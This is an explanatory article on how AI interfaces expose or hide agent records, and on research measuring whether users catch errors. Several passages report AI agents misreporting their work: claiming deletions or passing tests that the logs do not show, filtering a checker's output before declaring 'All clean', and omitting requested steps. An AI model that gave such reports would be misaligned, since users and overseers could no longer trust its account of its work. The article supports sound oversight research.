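# How interface design affects whether users can check what an AI did

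## What can a user check, and how is checking measured?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, such as a web browser, a file editor or a program that runs code. The user gets an answer and, depending on the product, some of the record behind it, such as the pages the agent opened, the code it ran, its written reasoning and a message about what it did. Chatbots that search the web or analyse a spreadsheet leave a similar but smaller record. Agents make mistakes and sometimes describe work they never did, so users have to judge an answer before acting on it. The interface determines how much of the record they can see when they do. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computer systems, have tried many ways of presenting the record. Some help people find errors, while others mostly make people more confident. Researchers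 can distinguish these effects only if they measure whether people find errors as well as how confident they feel.

### The records one request leaves

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave a request to people trying out a browser agent called Magentic-UI. The request was to work out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets for four visits to the Seattle Aquarium in a year.

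The agent starts with a plan, which the user can edit in Magentic-UI before anything happens. While it works, the model may also produce a reasoning trace, which is step-by-step text that comes before an answer. It acts through tool calls. A tool call is one request to run an outside function, such as opening a page or clicking a button, together with its inputs and the result. The software around the model records these calls and results in the action log. *How tool use works*, documentation from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model produces a structured request, and other software carries it out and returns the result to the conversation. The task ends with a final answer, here a sum in dollars, and a closing report, the message in which the agent tells the user what it did and what the result was. In a chat window,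 the answer and report often appear as one block of text.

| Record | In the aquarium task | Who or what produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Find ticket prices, find pass prices, compare | The model, sometimes with the user's edits |
| Reasoning trace | Working out whether a two-year-old needs a ticket | The model; a second model may summarise it |
| Action log | Every page opened and what came back | The software around the model |
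| Sources | The aquarium's price page | The site's owner; the model picks which pages to cite |
| Executed code and its output | A subtraction and its result | The model writes the code; the machine that runs it produces the output |
| Final answer | The saving in dollars | The model |
| Closing report | An account of which prices the agent looked up | The model |

The reasoning trace users see can be even further removed from the model's work. Anthropic tells developers that they receive only a summary of Claude's reasoning, never the raw text. According to a 2025 copy of its *extended thinking* page, a different model writes the summary.

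Most of the right-hand column is therefore the model's own account of its work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) calls the plan and the closing report narration and contrasts them with the log, which the agent does not write. The log is thus the only independent evidence of what the agent did. If the closing report mentions the aquarium's official website but the log contains no visit to it, the log is more credible than the report.

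Interfaces can make it hard to tell a log from an agent's description of its own actions. In another task from the Magentic-UI study, a participant ordering pizza read on screen that three items had been added to the cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser held two. The text was the agent's description, though it looked like a log.

An accurate log also has limits. It can show that the agent opened a price page, but not that it read the right price. The model also influences what the log captures, because it chooses the inputs to each call. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran a code checker through a filter that kept only lines containing the word "Checked". The remaining line said that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and the agent reported "All clean." Although the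 log was accurate, the filter had left out the part of the output that mattered, and a later check found a formatting error.

### How displays differ

Two products can hold identical records and give users very different chances of spotting a problem. A lot depends on the display default, which is what a user sees without clicking, hovering or changing a setting. A log folded behind a small arrow is still available, but users must click to open it, and they need some reason to be suspicious before they do.

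*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of the work checking can take when the code is folded behind a button. A product manager uploads website data to Google's Gemini app and asks where foreign mobile shoppers run into trouble. The answer highlights South Africa, where 31.3% of users abandon their sessions between filling a cart and checking out. To find out which users that percentage is based on, the manager has to click "Show code" and read several pieces of Python. One computes that 67.3% of South African mobile users put something in a cart, and another that 36% reached the checkout. The reported figure is the difference, so it is a percentage of all South African mobile users. Many readers would take it as a percentage of those who had filled a cart, but that rate would be about 47%.

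Law and colleagues built an alternative that attaches the number to its provenance, the record of the source, action or computation that produced it. Hovering over "31.3%" shows the filters, the sequence of events and the subtraction. Their design changes two things at once. It links the evidence to a particular claim, which the code did not do, and it shows the evidence on hover, so users no longer have to click and know some programming.

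A complete log of a browsing session is tedious to read, so Magentic-UI lets users collapse a group of actions into a short summary. But when a model writes the summary, users are again reading a model's account of the actions, while the log, the only record the model did not write, is hidden.

Timing matters because a plan or a request for approval comes before the action, while the user can still prevent it. Sources and closing reports usually come with the answer or after it, when the user can at most find and repair a mistake.

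### Three failures to catch

The simplest failure is a wrong result, where the family would not save the amount the agent reports. The record may contain a clue, such as a ticket price for the wrong day, but often the user can be sure only by looking up the prices and redoing the calculation.

A claim can also lack support from its own evidence, even if it is true. In several of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one. Perhaps more often, the evidence is real but is about something else. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a paper on AI agents that write up research, distinguishes numbers that no experiment produced from real results that the agent reports for the wrong experiment, metric or run. Yang and colleagues found the same error in software work, where an agent pushed a fix and declared the live service "deployed and healthy" based on a health check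 of the previous version. A user who sees only that a check passed will miss this error unless they ask what was checked.

Agents sometimes report actions they never took. In a Gmail clean-up from *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of deceptive behaviour in agents, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota, deleted nothing and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich quote a coding agent that reported "All tests pass" in a session whose log shows only text searches through the test files. Checking the log is enough to show that such reports are false, whatever the agent's motives. Accordingly, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, define overclaiming as reporting work that the agent's own transcript shows it did not do, regardless of the quality of the delivered work. Omissions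 are harder to catch. Another agent in *AgentDecept* added the items a user had requested in Spotify but skipped the removals the user had also asked for, then reported the additions and marked the task complete. Every action it reported had happened, so the user would have had to compare the report with the original request to notice the omission.

In practice, one of these failures can occur without the others. An agent can get the saving right but invent the website it took the prices from, or fail at the task and say so honestly. A display that exposes one failure may not expose another. A link to the aquarium's price page helps a user spot an unsupported price, but it doesn't help them check the agent's claim that it emailed the booking office.

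*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) showed 73 experienced users short scenarios drawn from complaints on Reddit. The kinds of failure that participants rated as more severe were also the ones they thought harder to notice. The study did not test whether participants could find failures.

### Measuring whether people catch errors

To measure whether users notice errors, researchers show them a mix of correct and wrong outputs and ask them to accept or reject each one. Some of the wrong outputs contain an agent's own mistakes, and others contain seeded errors, which the researchers insert deliberately. The error-detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that users identify as wrong. Accepting the remaining wrong outputs is overreliance. It may come from automation bias (the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself)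 or from evidence that is too obscure to use. False rejection is judging a correct output to be wrong. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones because the user can tell them apart.

Some researchers want a stricter test of that last idea, because a person may accept a correct answer only because they already believed it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used a pair of measures designed for this. Participants answer alone, see the AI's advice and then answer again. The measures are how often people switch when they were wrong and the AI was right, and how often they keep their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. This design works well for medical images or quiz questions but less well for agents, since someone who asks an agent to look up aquarium prices usually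 has no first answer to compare.

Many studies report trust questionnaire scores, which are easier to collect than measures of detection, but trust is an attitude to a system as a whole, while detection happens one output at a time. Raees and Papangelis point out that people can put high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them. A display that made every output look more reliable, including the wrong ones, would raise both trust scores and overreliance. Some behavioural measures also don't account for whether the AI's advice was correct. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two such measures, the switch fraction (how often people drop their own answer for the AI's) and the weight of advice (how far they move towards the AI's answer).

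Clicks show that someone opened the evidence, but not that they understood it. In the Magentic-UI research, some participants looked at the supporting material, wrote that it seemed to be all there, and accepted a wrong answer. A missing click is also ambiguous if the evidence was already on the screen, because the participant may have read it without clicking. Confidence can mislead too. In the last of the Magentic-UI studies, which had only 12 participants, a redesigned display barely changed accuracy but raised confidence, most of all where participants had accepted a wrong output. Law and colleagues asked participants how accurate each claim seemed. This comes closer to measuring checking, because researchers can compare ratings of correct and incorrect claims, but a participant who gives a claim a lower rating may still not reject it.

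### When catching more errors is not an improvement

Even the error-detection rate can be misleading on its own, since a user who rejects every output scores 100%. Suppose an agent produces 100 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and researchers test two displays.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected, of 20 | 12 | 16 |
| Correct outputs rejected, of 80 | 4 | 20 |
| Error-detection rate | 60% | 80% |
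| False-rejection rate | 5% | 25% |
| Overall accuracy | 88% | 76% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.7 | −0.1 |

Users of display B make the right call less often overall. They are right even less often than someone who accepted all 100 outputs without reading them, who would be right 80 times. A paper that reported only detection would still recommend display B.

The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise and which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied to people who supervise AI. Imagine that each output gives the user some impression of wrongness. Wrong outputs tend to give a stronger impression than correct ones, but the two bell curves overlap. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between their peaks in standard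 deviations, and so measures how well the user can tell wrong from right. The criterion, c, is where the user draws the line between accepting and rejecting. With H for the detection rate, F for the false-rejection rate, and z for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

For display A, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so d' is 1.9. For display B, the values are 0.84 and −0.67, so d' is 1.5. The criterion falls from 0.7 to about −0.1, so users of display B reject outputs on much weaker evidence of error. They are more suspicious but no better at telling errors from correct outputs. If users of display A had lowered their criterion until they also caught 16 errors, they would have rejected about 12 correct outputs, compared with the 20 that users of display B rejected.

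If the 100 judgments are independent, the change in criterion is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real. The drop in d' is smaller than its standard error and could easily be due to chance. In a small study, a participant may also see only two wrong outputs and catch both, which gives a detection rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the usual correction, which is to add half to the number of hits and one to the number of wrong outputs, and to do the same for false rejections. This changes a detection rate of two out of two to 0.83.

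Making users more suspicious may still be the right choice. Display B prevents four missed errors but causes sixteen needless rejections, so it is better when a missed error does more than four times as much harm as a false alarm. That could well be true for a payment but probably isn't for a restaurant recommendation. The ideal criterion depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and on how common errors are. Higher sensitivity helps in either case, because users can catch more errors without rejecting more good work.

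Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, some without help and others with one of four kinds of AI assistance. The three designs that included a recommendation made people more inclined to say the theme was present. Neither accuracy nor d' differed significantly between the groups, so a study that measured only performance would have missed this shift.

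Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a larger shift in *Beyond Accuracy*, where they had five language models review another model's recommendations. They varied how much detail each recommendation gave about its own checking, and whether labels tied each piece of evidence to the option it concerned. The reviewers caught at least 99% of the errors regardless of the level of detail, but for the most susceptible reviewer, false rejections rose from 58% to 96% as the detail increased. Labelling the evidence sharply reduced false rejections but did not eliminate them. The reviewers were all language models, so whether people would react the same way is an open question.

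## What do the main products show by default?

Chat apps usually put links to web sources in the answer. They tend to hide the model's reasoning and any code it ran until the user clicks to see them, or leave them out. Agents that work for minutes or hours show their progress as they go, but what a user can read afterwards is often less clear. Companies change these displays often, so any description of them needs a date.

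### Web sources

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, compared nine chat systems in the first week of July 2025: ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Hunyuan, Mistral, Perplexity and Qwen. They asked each system the same 30 questions and classified the references that appeared on screen. All nine placed references inline, within the text of the answer. Six also used a sidebar, five a footer and two a header.

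Of the nine systems, five used numbers for inline references, seven used icons and seven used some text. Numbers take up little room but give no information about the source. Users could click on references in all nine, and in seven they could also hover over them, typically to see a preview. The classification covers the features each product had, which is not quite the same as what a reader sees by default. For example, it doesn't distinguish a sidebar that is always open from one that opens on request.

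The number of references also varied, with ChatGPT averaging 9.5 per answer and DeepSeek 2.1. Claude gave exactly ten every time, even when Ouyang and Narechania repeated a question in a new chat. They suspect a fixed setting in the software. If they are right, the number of links under a Claude answer doesn't show how well supported the answer is.

In ChatGPT's original design, a "Sources" button below the answer opened a sidebar with the references, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search*. By August 2026, some users had to open a three-dot menu first and choose "View sources", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* (2026). It was unclear whether this was a test or a permanent change. The extra click matters most for pages that appear only in the sidebar, because the answer itself has no link to them.

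According to OpenAI's help page from the same month, *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, answers that use web search "may include citations", and the Sources button appears "when available". On a desktop browser, users can point at a citation to preview the source. OpenAI advises them to open the source, check that it supports the answer and look at when it was published.

Some mistakes happen before ChatGPT finds any source. ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more search queries, and it may use saved memories to do so. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for nearby restaurants and ChatGPT searches for vegan ones in San Francisco, because it remembers that the user is vegan and lives there. If the memory is out of date, the search can be wrong even when every link in the answer is genuine. OpenAI explains the rewriting on its help page but doesn't mention anywhere users can read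 the queries.

Claude's documentation is more definite. As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Enable and use web search* says users will see an indicator while Claude searches, and then an answer with citations, source links and "relevant quotes when appropriate". A quotation lets users compare the claim with the source's wording without leaving the chat. But the model selects which words to quote, so it may leave out a passage that contradicts the claim.

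Perplexity shows numbered citations inline without a click, according to *ChatGPT sources less visible*, by the marketing agency WebFX. WebFX reported an average of about 21 sources per answer, compared with seven or eight for ChatGPT. It compiled these figures for website owners who want traffic, and they're only a rough guide.

### Reasoning

The Claude app shows a "Thinking" label with a timer while the model works. Users can click it to read a summary of the reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* (December 2026). The summary occasionally breaks off with a message that the rest is unavailable. Anthropic says this happens when its safety systems flag part of the reasoning as potentially harmful.

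People who use Claude through other companies' apps may see less of its reasoning. Those apps connect to the model through an API, an interface for developers, which by default returns no readable reasoning from newer Claude models. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that developers can switch on summaries of the reasoning. A user who sees no reasoning in such an app can't tell whether the model did none or the developer left the default in place.

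Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves each session to the user's disk, but by default the files don't include the model's reasoning in readable form. *Claude Code's "extended thinking" is a summary*, by 0o_MrPatrick_o0, describes opening those files to read the reasoning and finding only a string of 600 characters. The string is an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the software sends back to Anthropic so that the model can continue from where it stopped. bcherny, a member of the Claude Code team, warned on Hacker News that anyone analysing saved sessions might wrongly conclude from the missing text that the model hadn't reasoned. Users can restore summaries by changing a line in a settings file.

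ChatGPT has also shown an edited version of its reasoning. In February 2025, OpenAI changed the display for its o3-mini model to follow the actual reasoning more closely. TestingCatalog's *ChatGPT update adds canvas sharing and improved reasoning transparency* reported that users still found it more like a summary than a step-by-step account, and that OpenAI acknowledged this. By mid-2026, ChatGPT's Thinking model sometimes displayed a short preamble before reasoning, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just made it easier to pick the right model*. A preamble lets the user correct a misunderstanding early, but it can't show what the model does afterward.

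### Executed code and agent activity

When someone uploads a spreadsheet and asks for an average, ChatGPT may write and run Python code to calculate it. OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* tells users to review that code. They can do so by selecting "View Analysis" when the option appears in an answer, according to the University of Maine System's *ChatGPT*. Gemini has a similar "Show code" button, which the product manager with the website data had to use.

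Claude used to have a similar button. In late 2025, Anthropic's *Enabling and using the analysis tool* told users that "View analysis" revealed the exact code and its output. A newer feature lets Claude work on files in a small computer of its own, and its help page is vaguer. Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* (November 2026) says users get "user-friendly summaries" of Claude's actions and can "review and audit" them, but it doesn't specify where the code appears or how many clicks it takes to reach.

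Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work such as sorting files, filling in web forms and writing reports. While it runs, users see progress indicators for each step and some of its "reasoning and approach", according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* (November 2026). But Anthropic also encourages people to describe what they want, "step away, and come back to finished work". People who do this miss the progress display, and the page doesn't describe a log that they could read on their return.

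When Cowork uses a browser in the mode where it doesn't stop to ask about every step, an automated safety check can access the latest screenshot, and Anthropic may keep a copy in its record of the check. That screenshot would help a user check whether the agent had chosen the right date on a booking form, but the help page doesn't mention any way to view it.

Programmers who use Claude Code can usually see much more. Simon Willison, a software developer, posted a session from February 2026 in which the desktop app showed the shell commands the agent ran (instructions to the computer's operating system), their output and the screenshot of a web page that the agent then inspected. Willison could use the same screenshot to judge whether the page was in order. Since April 2026, the desktop app has let users choose how much of the agent's tool activity to see, with Verbose, Normal and Summary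 views, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Rebuilds Claude Code Desktop App Around Parallel Sessions* (2026).

Claude Code's session files also record its tool calls. After a 2026 update reduced the file activity shown on screen, one developer built a program that reads these files and reconstructs which documents the agent opened and changed, according to Tessl's *Claude Code hid file access data*. Anthropic's *Claude Code power user tips* suggests logging every shell command with a hook, a small script that runs automatically at a set point. Both options are realistic for a programmer, but not for most people who use Cowork to sort receipts.

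In workplaces, some of the record goes to administrators. Since May 2026, they have been able to view the activity of ChatGPT's shared workspace agents in an admin console, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu release notes*. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork*, the company offers its largest customers usage analytics and a feed in OpenTelemetry, a standard format for monitoring software. An administrator can use such records to investigate an incident, but the employee who has to decide whether to send the agent's report to a client may never see them.

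| Product and record | Without a click | With a click or hover | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, web sources | Inline citations on some answers | Preview, source page, list of sources (sometimes two clicks) | Aug 2026 |
| ChatGPT, executed code | The result | Python code, when "View Analysis" appears | Aug 2026 |
| Claude, web sources | Citations, links, some quotations | Source page | Oct 2026 |
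| Claude, reasoning | "Thinking" label and timer | Summary, sometimes incomplete; never the original | Dec 2026 |
| Claude, executed code | Summaries of actions; help page unclear about code | Review of actions; help page doesn't explain how | Nov 2026 |
| Claude Cowork, agent activity | Progress indicators, some reasoning | Help page describes no log | Nov 2026 |
| Claude Code desktop, tool calls | Depends on the view chosen | Verbose, Normal or Summary view | Apr 2026 |
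| Gemini, web sources | Inline references | Further details outside the text | July 2025 |
| Gemini, executed code | The result | Python code behind "Show code" | 2026 |
| Perplexity, web sources | Numbered inline citations | Source page | Sept 2026 |

### Why companies summarise or hide reasoning

When Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the ability to reason at length in early 2025, it made the raw text of its reasoning visible, arguing that seeing how Claude thinks "makes it easier to understand and check its answers". A few months later, with Claude 4, Anthropic switched to summaries, and it has since stopped offering the original text through any display setting. Companies have given four kinds of reasons for such changes.

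One reason to summarize reasoning traces is readability, since a trace can run to many pages and most people would rather read a paragraph. But when Anthropic introduced its summaries, it estimated that only about 5% of thought processes were long enough to need one. That share has probably grown because models now reason for longer, but length can't explain why users don't get the original text of short traces. Readability is a good reason to show a summary first, but it doesn't justify withholding the full text from someone who clicks for it.

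Another reason is speed, since the answer starts to appear sooner if Anthropic doesn't send reasoning that the app won't display. The Claude Code team gave the same reason for turning summaries off. This makes sense for an app that sorts customer emails with nobody watching. It is a weaker reason where a person will read the answer, because Anthropic describes the delay from summarising as minimal. Leaving the summary out doesn't save developers money, since they pay for the reasoning whether or not they receive any of it. Because the encrypted reasoning comes back with every answer, Anthropic could in principle produce a summary later, when a user asks for one.

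Companies may also hide a model's raw reasoning to make the model harder to copy. A competitor can train its own model on another model's outputs, which is known as distillation, and detailed reasoning is especially useful for this. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the raw text. Anthropic gives the broader reason of "preventing misuse". On several newer models, Anthropic may also refuse requests meant to get the model to write out its internal reasoning in the answer.

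This is probably the strongest reason for withholding the original, and a summary does give a copier less to work with. But users who have no interest in building a model then pay for reasoning they can't read, even when it is stored on their own computers. Companies could make exceptions for people they trust. In mid-2025, Anthropic still invited developers who needed the full reasoning of Claude 4 models to contact its sales team. An auditor or a hospital could make a good case for such access.

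The last is safety, which covers two concerns. Anthropic's app sometimes cuts the summary short because a model may work through dangerous information before reaching a harmless answer. The user learns that something is missing, but can't judge whether it affected the answer. In 2024, OpenAI wanted to monitor a model's unpolished reasoning for signs of manipulation, and feared that training the model to make its reasoning presentable would undermine this monitoring. That is a good reason not to polish the text, but a company could still let users read it if it were willing to publish some embarrassing passages.

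These reasons apply mainly to the model's reasoning and are much weaker for tool calls. A log of which files an agent opened already exists, so displaying it takes little extra time, and it gives a competitor less to train on than the reasoning would. Long logs are still hard to read, and some contain passwords or private data, but software can collapse a log or mask a password without deleting the rest of the record.

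### What companies tell developers to show

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish advice for developers who build on their models, and their advice on citations sets a higher standard than many chat apps meet. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature that returns the exact passages supporting each claim, so that an app can display them beside it. OpenAI's *Citation formatting* tells developers to decide what the model may cite and to validate the result before the user sees it. A program can easily check that a cited passage exists, but checking that the passage supports the claim is much harder, and readers most need help with that check.

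When Claude executes code, Anthropic returns each command and its result to the developer, followed by the model's text. Whoever designs the app decides whether users see any of it.

Anthropic recommends showing a status line at each step for agents that run for a while. Some newer models can write a short update before a tool call about what they have just found and what they will do next. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, an agent fixing a login problem writes, "Confirmed the retry path never refreshes the expired token," and then names the file it is editing. Developers can display these updates while keeping the rest of the reasoning hidden.

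The updates are easy to read, and a user who sees the agent heading for the wrong file can stop it in time. But the text on screen is a summary of the model's own account of its work. If the agent writes "confirmed" when a test never ran, the status line will repeat the mistake. The models also write fewer updates in long chains of tool calls, where users probably need them most. Anthropic suggests asking for them in the prompt. A safer design would put each update next to the tool call it introduces, so the user could compare the two.

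### What the EU AI Act requires

Companies are mostly free to make these choices themselves. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets rules on logs and human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that screens job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness or grades students, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices.

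Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace dangerous situations and monitor how the systems work. Under Article 13, a system must be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and its instructions must explain, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. Article 14 requires a design that enables the people overseeing the system to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The design must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

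These articles give designers a lot of discretion. Article 12 requires a log but doesn't require that it be shown by default to the person making the decision. A recruiter could approve a bad shortlist while the full record sits behind three menus. Article 14 requires awareness of automation bias, which a company might try to meet with a training session or an on-screen warning. The article doesn't set a minimum error-detection rate or require companies to measure one.

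Under the original 2024 text, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 for products.

An ordinary chatbot falls outside Articles 12 to 14. If someone asks ChatGPT or Claude to compare ticket prices, the Act doesn't entitle them to a log of the pages it opened. The main transparency duty towards them, in Article 50, is to make clear that they are dealing with an AI. But using the same chatbot to rank job applicants is a high-risk use, and a company that repurposes it this way can take on the legal duties of the system's provider.

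## Why do people accept wrong output when the evidence is on the screen?

Psychologists were studying automation bias in cockpits decades before the EU's AI Act mentioned it by name. A pilot who obeys a false alarm while the gauges show nothing wrong has much the same problem as someone who forwards an agent's report without noticing that the log contradicts it. Researchers have two main explanations. One is that automation draws people's attention away from other evidence, so they miss it or give it too little weight. The other is that people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain, and often decide not to check. Designers need to know which is right, because making evidence quicker to check should help a lot if effort is the obstacle, but much less if attention is.

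### The cockpit experiments

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students use a simple flight simulator. The students steered with a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed one button when they passed a marker on a map, and pressed another when a gauge moved into the red. Half also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told all the students that the instruments were always right, and warned those with the aid that it could fail.

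Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce (errors of omission), while students without an aid missed only 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its false instructions, even though the instruments contradicted them (errors of commission).

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives more detail on an experiment with the same design and error rates. Across 100 events, each student with the aid had six chances to make each kind of error. Only one student followed none of the false instructions and 23% followed all six, so the high average didn't come from a few careless students. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

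The students thought the aid was less reliable than it was, guessing on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. A questionnaire about trust would therefore have given little warning of how often they would obey it. Students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Checking a gauge took only a glance, so effort alone probably doesn't explain these errors. But the joystick needed almost constant attention, and the students had nothing at stake except course credit. Pilots have better reasons to be careful, yet they made similar mistakes in a simulated flight described in Aviation Today. A warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would help them confirm a fire, but nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards,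 they said that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running.

### Training, experience and a second person

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little to notice when it fails, and it appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency overlaps with automation bias and that attention is central to both. A person may never look at a gauge, or may look at it without taking in the reading.

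In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey found that experts as well as novices were susceptible to complacency, and that simple practice didn't cure it. They also concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals.

One of Skitka's later experiments supports most of this but leaves open the possibility that training helps. In it, 144 students used the simulator alone or in pairs, and the pairs made as many errors as the students who worked alone. The second student in each pair also had to solve multiplication problems, so a partner who only checked might have helped more. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one.

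Teaching students about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them reduced errors of commission. These students followed an average of 2.6 of the six false instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. The lesson had no effect on omissions, probably because people can check a false instruction but have no reason to look when one is missing. Users of AI agents face the same difficulty when an agent skips part of a request and doesn't mention it in the final report.

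### Planted errors in chatbot answers

People who use chatbots accept errors that they could have caught. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people three tasks and a chatbot with planted errors. One task was to summarise a 700-word science article. The chatbot's summary changed 11 small facts, such as saying that sneezing flushes out "cells" instead of "particulates". Another task was to plan a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot gave 20 pieces of wrong information, including admission prices, which participants could check with a search engine.

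Liu and colleagues recorded clicks, scrolling and pasting to see which habits went with accepting the errors. In trip planning, people who accepted many errors typically pasted text five or six times in a minute, often whole paragraphs, and left it unedited. People who accepted few errors pasted one to three times and sometimes revised the text. They also tended to read the task carefully before using the chatbot. These are correlations, and people may have copied heavily because they were in a hurry, as they had only 15 minutes for each task.

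In a third task, ranking items by their usefulness for survival, a small group hesitated, questioned the chatbot and then adopted its answer anyway. They tried to check its answer, but the researchers had told the chatbot to defend its errors. Asking a chatbot whether it is sure is also a poor check outside the laboratory, because some chatbots abandon correct answers when a user objects.

Acceptance rates can also make people look more dependent on AI than they are. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 95 people judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4 gave them advice, and four of every 20 suggestions were wrong. On those four, participants chose the wrong answer 65% to 84% of the time, depending on the display and on whether they were trained tutors. But without AI, they were wrong on such items 52% to 54% of the time. The bad advice therefore added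 about 14 to 30 percentage points, and participants would probably have made most of the other errors without it.

The trained tutors in this experiment accepted fewer wrong suggestions than the crowdworkers did. They also rejected more correct ones and were slightly less accurate overall, at 71% compared with 75%. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 80%. Expertise seems to have made the tutors more suspicious of the advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

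Other experiments have found much lower rates of automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, and in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%) they dropped a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice. The 560 include cases where the advice was right, so the rate after wrong advice must have been higher. Time pressure didn't change how often this happened, but it made the resulting errors larger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found automation bias rates below 10% in both groups. Both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice.

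In both experiments, participants gave their own judgement before they saw the AI's, so they had already looked at the evidence and had an answer to defend. Most people who ask an agent to compare prices have not looked at the evidence or formed an answer of their own, so the low rates may not apply to them.

Motivation may explain some of the difference too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used crowdworkers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. All four studies without automation bias used experts on tasks like their own work. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. But experts can also check faster and know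 better what to look for, so these studies can't separate motivation from skill.

### Deciding that a check isn't worth it

People may accept wrong output because checking it takes effort. The best evidence for this comes from a maze experiment in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the error.

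The highlighted path made no clear difference in small or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest ones, which were 50 by 50 squares. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people can solve a small maze about as quickly as they can check a path, so the path saves them little effort. In a large maze, following a line is much easier than searching for the exit. They had expected an effect in medium mazes too, so the saving may have to be large before it changes what people do.

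Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried giving the path in words, as a list such as "left, left, up, right, down". The list contained the same information as the highlighted line, but people had to trace it through the maze themselves. Overreliance was about as high as with no explanation. The researchers think many earlier experiments failed for a similar reason. If an explanation of a reading-comprehension answer takes as long to read as the passage, people have little reason to use it.

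Participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer in a large maze earned 50 cents instead of one cent. The maze and the display stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that overreliance is partly a choice. In the last experiment, participants could trade some of their pay for an explanation. They gave up more for explanations that highlighted the path than for written ones, and more in medium mazes than in small ones.

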